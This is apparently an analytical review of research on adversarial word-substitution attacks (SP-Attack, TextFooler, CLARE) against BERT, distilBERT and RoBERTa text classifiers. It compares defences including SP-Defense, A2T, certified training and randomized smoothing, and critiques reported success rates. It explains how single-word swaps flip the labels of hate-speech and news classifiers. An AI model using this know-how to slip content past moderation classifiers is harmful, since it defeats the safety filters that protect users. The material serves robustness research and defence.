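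The published recipe for SP-Defense makes new edits in every batch, so the edits can change as the classifier does. Chandler instead describes retraining on adversarial sentences that testers have already found. SP-Defense doesn't use the κ ranking or SP-Attack's list of 50 words, but high-κ words probably appear often in its edits because the gradient tends to favour them.

SP-Defense keeps the original label after changing a word, without checking that the label is still correct. If it changes "a good film" to "a bad film", it trains the classifier to label "a bad film" as positive. This would raise ρ while making the classifier less accurate on reviews. Xu and colleagues don't report whether their retrained classifiers still change their answer when an edit changes the correct label. Having readers label a few hundred edited texts could test this.

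### The two methods it competed with

Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense with random augmentation, which gives the classifier the same 20,000 extra batches but makes only random substitutions. They also compared it with A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which Yoo and Qi (2021) designed in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* to reduce the computation needed for retraining on adversarial examples.

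A2T attacks part of the training set before each pass through it, usually until it has adversarial versions equal to 20% of the set. It then trains on the original and edited texts together, with equal weight on the two losses. To decide which words to replace first, it scores word i by

importance(i) = ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of word i‖₁

where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. One pair of passes gives this score for every word, while TextFooler needs a separate run for each deletion. A2T then tries near-synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and checks sentence similarity with a small model. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

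Yoo and Qi found that this training reduced the success rate of the same attack by up to 70% and also helped against a version that took its substitutes from BERT. In another test, they collected 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier. The retrained classifier got over 70% of them right on two of the datasets. This test is easier than a new attack because the examples exploit the ordinary classifier's weaknesses, not those of the retrained one.

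A2T can change several words but only to near-synonyms, while SP-Defense changes one word and can use any word in the vocabulary. SP-Defense is therefore closer to the attack in the main comparison. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report that retraining BERT was also much faster with SP-Defense, taking 1.1 to 1.4 hours compared with 3.5 to 15.0 hours with A2T.

The amount of training differed too. A2T ran for three passes through the data, as Yoo and Qi recommend. On MR, which has about 8,500 training reviews in their split, that is about 30,000 examples, while SP-Defense's 20,000 batches of 32 contain 640,000. Random augmentation is the better control because it used the same number of batches as SP-Defense.

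### Success rates after retraining

The table gives SP-Attack's success rate against each classifier, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Dataset | No retraining | Random | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT | MR | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT | SST2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT | HATE | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
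| distilBERT | AG | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| distilBERT | MR | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| distilBERT | SST2 | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| distilBERT | HATE | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | AG | 78.7% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa | MR | 85.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| RoBERTa | SST2 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| RoBERTa | HATE | 86.1% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 32.3% |

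Xu and colleagues report average falls of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for distilBERT in the abstract of the journal version. (The distilBERT rows average 21.1; the difference is probably due to rounding.) The abstract leaves out RoBERTa, which has a larger average fall of 43.5 points.

Chandler writes that attacks succeeded 66% of the time against competing methods and that the team's system cut this "almost in half, to 33.7 percent". The 66% matches random augmentation in the first row, and the 33.7% matches SP-Defense. A2T, the stronger competitor, lowered the rate to 62.7%. The comparison also understates SP-Defense's improvement over the ordinary classifier, which is 49 percentage points.

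SP-Defense brought no gain in two cases that the averages hide. One is RoBERTa on SST2, where the success rate rose from 68.1% to 70.8%. With no more than 1,000 test sentences, a difference this small could be chance, but there was clearly no large improvement. SST2 is generally the hardest dataset for SP-Defense, which beat A2T there by less than a point on BERT.

The other case is distilBERT on MR, where the rate barely changed. The starting rate looks strange, because SP-Attack's success rate on MR was 20 points lower against distilBERT than against BERT, while CLARE and TextFooler each succeeded about as often against both. SP-Attack may have had a poor word list for distilBERT, in which case the true benefit of retraining would be larger than the table shows.

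Accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed. With SP-Defense, it fell by about half a point on average across all twelve classifiers, though it rose by 0.6 points for BERT on AG. The largest fall was for RoBERTa on hate speech, from 94.3% to 92.9%, which means about 25% more errors. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether these were missed insults or harmless posts that the classifier flagged.

### Robust on training sentences, less so on new ones

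For BERT on MR, ρ reached 99.8% after SP-Defense when the researchers measured it on training reviews, but only 83.1% on test reviews. The difference is easier to see in the share of sentence-word pairs that flip, which is 1 − ρ. These are the shares for BERT:

| Dataset | Training: before | Training: after | Test: before | Test: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 8.5% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| MR | 13.6% | 0.2% | 22.8% | 16.9% |
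| SST2 | 25.3% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| HATE | 27.4% | 3.4% | 28.6% | 7.5% |

On MR, retraining nearly eliminated flips on the training reviews but reduced them by only about a quarter on the test reviews. Memorization is a likely cause. The extra training covers 640,000 examples, or about 75 passes through the MR training set, and replacing one word in a review still leaves some 31 words by which the classifier can recognize it. On AG, the same number of batches is only about five passes, and the gap between training and test is much smaller. Random augmentation produced a similar gap on MR, with a ρ of 98.2% on training reviews and 80.7% on test reviews, so the gap can arise without gradient-chosen edits.

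The gains on test sentences are the ones that matter, because attackers and ordinary users will usually submit new texts. Xu and colleagues' abstract reports improvements in ρ of 14.6 points for BERT and 13.9 for distilBERT, but these were measured on training sentences. On test sentences, the gains were 8.7 and 8.4 points. Most of BERT's test gain comes from the hate speech dataset, and its average gain over the other three datasets is 4.6 points.

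### Did the attack get a new word list?

A fair test of SP-Defense has to rank the words again after retraining. If the test used the old list, a drop in flipped decisions would show only that the words on that list had lost their power.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they used the old word list or a fresh one. A fresh list seems more likely, because they estimated ρ for every retrained classifier, which gave them a new κ for every word with no extra computation. The odd result for distilBERT on MR also suggests a fresh list. Random augmentation raised SP-Attack's success rate there from 73.2% to 92.2%, and it would be surprising if retraining had made an old list so much more effective.

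Even a fresh list could easily miss the words that work best on new reviews. The paper defines κ on training sentences, and after SP-Defense the average word flips only about two in 1,000 training reviews on MR, so a ranking from such a sample would rest on very few flips.

After retraining, SP-Attack's success rate against RoBERTa on MR fell from 85.9% to 26.9%, but the share of pairs of a word and a test review that flip fell only from 21.0% to 16.1%. The average word could still flip at least 16% of the test reviews, while the 50 words ranked strongest together produced acceptable flips in only 27%. Perhaps most words now flip the same few fragile reviews, or the similarity check rejected many of the flips. But the results also give some reason to suspect that the list of 50 words was weak. Ranking the words on reviews that the classifier hasn't trained on, then repeating the attack, would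 show how much of the fall in success rate comes from greater robustness.

### Attacks that change several words

SP-Defense helps less against attacks that can keep editing. The table gives average falls over the four datasets for BERT, in percentage points.

| Attack | Fall in overall success rate | Fall when only one-word changes count |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| BAE | 3.8 | 6.5 |
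| CLARE | 5.9 | 17.4 |

CLARE's rate of one-word successes fell 17.4 points, but its overall success rate fell only 5.9 points, so a net increase in multi-word successes offset about two thirds of the loss. After retraining, attacks often still succeeded but needed more edits. On MR, for example, CLARE's overall success rate was still 80.4% after SP-Defense.

Xu and colleagues correctly point out that the overall rate fell in 20 of 24 cases for BERT and distilBERT, but many of the falls were tiny, such as BAE's on SST2, from 42.8% to 42.6%. On AG with BERT, A2T did slightly better than SP-Defense against all three attacks, which makes sense because A2T trains on edits that can involve several words.

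### Proving that no substitution works

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe, because a better search might have found a flip. Certified defences are meant to provide that proof. Yoo and Qi describe a family of them that includes 2019 methods by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

These methods start with a list of allowed substitutes for each word. For each number in the embedding, they take the lowest and highest values among the substitutes, which together define a box containing every substitute. Interval bound propagation then computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network, ending with the lowest score the correct label could get and the highest score any other label could get. If the correct label's lowest score is above the highest score for any other label, no combination of allowed substitutes can flip the label. Training raises the first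 bound relative to the second. On long film reviews from IMDB, certified training raised accuracy under adversarial word substitutions from 10% to 75%.

The box method can fail to certify a robust text because the boxes also contain points that match no word. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the classifier outputs "positive" if the two numbers add up to more than 2.5. Both words give 3, so the swap is harmless. But the box also contains (1, 1), which gives 2, so the method can't certify the text. This looseness can grow with every layer, which makes a model as deep as BERT difficult to certify. Dong and colleagues (2021) use a tighter shape, the convex hull, which in this example is the line between the two points, where every point gives 3.

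The proof covers only the listed substitutes. "Linux" is not a synonym of "goal", so a certificate for synonyms wouldn't rule out the kind of flip that κ measures.

Randomized smoothing can protect a prediction against a change to any single word. One version runs the classifier on many copies of a text, each with a different random selection of words visible and the rest masked, and takes a majority vote. If each copy shows 8 words of a 32-word review, a changed word is visible in only 25% of all possible copies, so it can switch at most 25% of the votes. With two labels, a correct label that wins more than 75% of the vote therefore keeps its majority whatever the new word is.

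This guarantee requires many runs of the classifier for every text, and the classifier has to judge a review from a quarter of its words. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method tests only a sample of the possible copies. For one-word changes, an exhaustive search gives certainty, since a row of zeros in the flip matrix proves that no tested word can flip that sentence. That search took 12 minutes per news story for BERT. On film reviews, any guarantee that covers every word would also cover words that should change the label.

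### Catching or replacing the odd word

A detector checks text for signs of editing without changing the classifier. One approach, based on word frequency, replaces each rare word with a more common synonym, runs the classifier again, and flags the text if the probabilities change sharply. This requires about one extra run per text and provides no guarantees.

A detector based on overall word frequency is suited to catching TextFooler's substitutions, because Hauser and colleagues found that its replacements on AG tend to be rare words. It probably wouldn't catch "Linux", because the strongest words on AG are fairly common. Xu and colleagues were able to draw 1,000 training stories containing each one for their removal test. A detector would have to measure how unusual "Linux" is in a football report, which overall frequency doesn't show.

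Perplexity filtering comes closer to that, because it uses a language model to find words that don't fit their surroundings. But checking each word separately takes dozens of runs per story, and SP-Attack already favours edits with low perplexity.

Other defences rewrite the input before classifying it. In his thesis, Xu describes one that uses the size of the gradient to find the words a prediction depends on, then has a language model replace them. It needs no retraining, and Xu reports that it improves robustness. However, it adds computation for every text and could replace a word that determines the correct label. An attacker might also target the step that picks the words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes an attack called TextExplanationFooler, which changes the output of common explanation methods without changing the prediction.

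Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that SP-Defense requires extra work only before the classifier goes into use. For a company that checks millions of messages, this could matter more than a few points of robustness.

### Changing the data instead

If a word is powerful because it appears mostly with one label, removing that imbalance from the training data should weaken it. Suppose 100 stories in AG mention "Linux" and 95 of them are about technology. Reducing technology's share to about 25%, the level expected by chance with four labels, would require discarding 93 of the 95 or adding 280 stories on other topics that mention "Linux". Discarding stories loses good examples, and there may not be enough real news stories to add.

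SP-Defense takes the second route artificially. Each time it inserts "Linux" into a sports or business story and keeps the label, it adds an example in which the word appears without the technology label. The new sentences are often nonsense, but they are very easy to produce.

Another option is to keep the data and reduce what the classifier learns from easy clues. Product-of-experts training, which one of the 2026 papers on SNLI used, multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a second model trained only on the clues. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each 50%. Trained alone, it would receive a correction proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the clue model gives the correct label 96%, the combined probability after rescaling is also 96%, and the correction shrinks to 0.04. The main model learns little from examples whose label is easy to predict from a word like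 "nobody", and more from the rest. This method requires training a second model and knowing roughly what the clues are, and it gives no guarantee for any particular sentence.

Both approaches risk making a classifier rely too little on words that are useful evidence, such as "Linux" in a real technology story. But BERT's accuracy on AG rose slightly after SP-Defense, which suggests that a classifier can learn to resist a single misplaced word while still using it in the right context.
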